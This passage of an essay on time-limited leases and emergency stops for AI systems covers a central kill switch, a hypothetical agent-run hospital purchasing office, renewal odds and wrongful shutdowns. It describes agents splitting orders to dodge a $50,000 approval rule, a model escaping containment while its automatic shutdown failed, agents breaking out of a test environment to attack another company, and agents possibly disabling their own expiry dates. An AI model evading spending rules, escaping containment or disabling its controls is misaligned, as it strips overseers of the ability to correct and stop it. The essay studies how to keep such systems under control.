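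A 90-day lease is too slow for an emergency, so the system also needs a way to stop immediately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, that central system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing.

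Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if someone has marked it to stop. The refusal may be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly between checks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests the system covers until the system works again. The reversion point, meaning what happens by default, is therefore a stop. Each job in effect has a lease of at most 35 seconds, although it renews automatically.

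An incident in September 2026 shows why that default is useful. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while the company's public products have separate emergency arrangements. Control Room also stops only a model's output. Perez lists six places where people can halt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, but halting the agent at any of them leaves in place the messages, orders and payments it has already sent.

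### A hospital purchasing office on a 90-day lease

Suppose a hospital lets a group of AI agents run its purchasing office. They compare prices, order everything from gloves to drugs, and pay suppliers, spending about $2 million a month. The hospital gives the office a 90-day lease with a $6 million budget. All the office's permissions, passwords and payment cards expire at midnight on day 90. The agents can pass part of the budget to other agents, but they can't give them any permission that lasts beyond that date. A human manager has to sign any order due for delivery more than 30 days after the lease ends.

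When an AI agent passes on its permission to buy something, the item can be bought twice. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent allowed to buy one item hands the job to two others, each of which is allowed to buy one. To prevent this, each agent should reserve the item against a shared limit before buying it. Checking the limit and reserving the item must happen in a single step, so that two agents can't both reserve the last item the limit allows.

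On day 60, an auditor and a pharmacist from outside the purchasing department start a review. They get prices from suppliers' invoices and delivery data from the storeroom's records, and they ask the wards about shortages. The agents can answer questions, but they can't spend money on the review or ask suppliers to support a renewal. On day 70, a committee votes on this office alone, not on all the hospital's AI systems at once. It can renew the lease, renew it with a smaller budget, or refuse. If the committee never meets, the lease lapses.

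The committee renews the lease three times. At the fourth review, it learns that the agents have been splitting large orders to avoid a rule that a manager must approve purchases over $50,000. It refuses to renew, which leaves 20 days for a wind-down. The agents immediately lose the power to sign new contracts, so they can't rush to place orders the way Norwegian municipalities rushed to spend before mergers. They can still reorder items from a list of essentials. The hospital tells suppliers and wards who will take over. Two human buyers, paid with money set aside under the lease, begin placing orders.

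Everything expires on the last day. The manager named in the lease for this task keeps the undelivered orders that the hospital needs and tries to cancel the rest. Nobody can take back the payments or confidential information that the agents have already sent. A technician looks for scheduled jobs and leftover copies, then tries to place an order with an old password to check that suppliers refuse it.

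The office had four of the five things an ending can stop, because it was never a separate legal entity. Its authority, its money and the agents that staffed it have ended. Human buyers continue the purchasing work because the hospital still needs gloves.

### What repeated renewals do to the odds

The lease ended the office only because the committee was willing to refuse renewal. If each renewal has a chance *p* of approval, regardless of earlier decisions, the office's chance of surviving *n* renewals is *p*^*n*. Twenty renewals of a 90-day lease take about five years. The office has a 36 percent chance of lasting that long if each renewal has a 95 percent chance of approval (0.95^20), and an 82 percent chance if each has a 99 percent chance (0.99^20).

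The committee's job is to refuse renewal when something is wrong. Neither number measures how well it does this, since a good office deserves renewal every time. Suppose the agents start splitting orders 45 days before a review, and each review has a chance *d* of catching it. The problem will last 45 + 90(1/*d* − 1) days on average, which is 135 days if reviewers catch it half the time and 855 days if they catch it one time in ten. In the second case, the committee will on average have renewed the lease nine times before catching the problem.

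### Wrongful and harmful stops

Making AI easier to stop also makes it easier to stop for bad reasons. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government, citing a way around the models' safeguards, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1.

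Even a justified stop can do damage. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. An agent can also be too easy to stop. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down and delete its files.

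These are good reasons to verify who is giving the order, plan the sequence of a shutdown, and let people appeal. They don't count heavily against leases, because everyone knows the end date in advance and can prepare for it. A committee might still refuse a renewal out of prejudice or internal politics. The hospital could allow an appeal, but if the agents kept working in the meantime, appealing would become a way to extend the lease. For an office that has been evading spending rules, it seems better to keep the agents off during an appeal and accept an occasional mistake.

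### Routine approvals and interrupted services

If people have to approve things too often, they may stop thinking about each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that excessive requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. A hospital with 200 AI systems on 90-day leases would face about 800 renewal decisions a year, or roughly three every working day. A committee would probably approve them in batches, as presidents do when renewing advisory committees.

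One answer is to vary the length of a lease with the risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* does this on a much shorter scale, letting an agent hold extra permission to read data for up to 60 minutes but permission to change it for only 20. The hospital could give a one-year lease to a system that only checks stock levels and keep the 90-day lease for one that spends money. With fewer renewals, the committee would have more time for each, but a fault could run longer before the next review, and the committee could still renew a lease without reading the evidence.

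Expiry can also interrupt a service that people need. Voting on day 70 instead of day 89 reduces this danger, as does keeping human buyers ready. But a hospital that bought AI to save money will be tempted to let those buyers go. Once it does, refusing a renewal means running out of supplies, so the committee will accept almost any terms, like the legislator in the earlier bargaining example. The hospital therefore has to keep paying for a fallback if it wants the committee to be able to refuse, and for a minor system that may not be worth the expense.

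### Where the comparison with agencies fails

Public agencies persist because of human interests, permanent laws and habit, so we can't use their survival rates to predict how long AI systems will last. The rules about reviewers, notice and unfinished duties apply better to AI because they concern people. The hospital's committee can be as careless as a legislature, and the company that sells the agents has as much reason to lobby as mohair ranchers do.

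The clearest difference between an AI model and an organization is that the model can easily be copied. When an agency closes, its staff scatter, and rebuilding it may take years. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can make a copy that works as well as the original. This also makes it harder to verify that a model has been permanently shut down. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Perez notes that an outsider can't readily confirm such a deletion, so the order relied on the company's own sworn statement.

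Software can also enforce some endings more strictly than a law can. A bank's computer can reject an expired key every time, though somebody at the bank can still issue a new one.

A capable agent might also try to get around its controls. Among 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. A driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. His data end in May 2026. That July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were not resisting a shutdown, but agents that can do this might also be able to disable an expiry date stored on their own computer. The bank, the suppliers and the company hosting the agents should therefore each enforce the date.
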